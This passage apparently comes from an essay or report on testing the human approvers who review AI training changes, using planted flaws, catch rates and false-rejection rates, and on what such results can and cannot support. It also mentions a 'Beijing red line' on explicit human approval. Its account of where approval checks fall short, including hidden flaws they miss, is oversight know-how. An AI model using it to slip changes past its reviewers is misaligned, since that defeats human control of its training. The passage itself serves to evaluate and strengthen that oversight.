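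The records establish that someone approved a particular change, and a seeded-flaw test adds nothing to that claim. The records would also satisfy the most literal reading of the Beijing red line on "explicit human approval".

The test is best at checking whether approvers pay attention, because someone who doesn't read the proposals can hardly achieve both a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate. Missing easy flaws suggests inattention, but an approver could also read every page and not know enough to see the problem. The log of checks and a practice session with the same flaws help to distinguish these explanations.

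A catch rate supports a claim about the approvers' competence only for the types and difficulty of flaw that the testers planted, and for the AI system, tools and workload of that period. A company could justify a statement such as "last year our approvers stopped 24 of 40 planted flaws, of nine types that our engineers understand, and rejected 4 of 40 sound proposals". The 95% interval for that catch rate runs from 45% to 74%. The company couldn't justify saying that its approvers stop 60% of bad training changes, because that would include the hidden ones.
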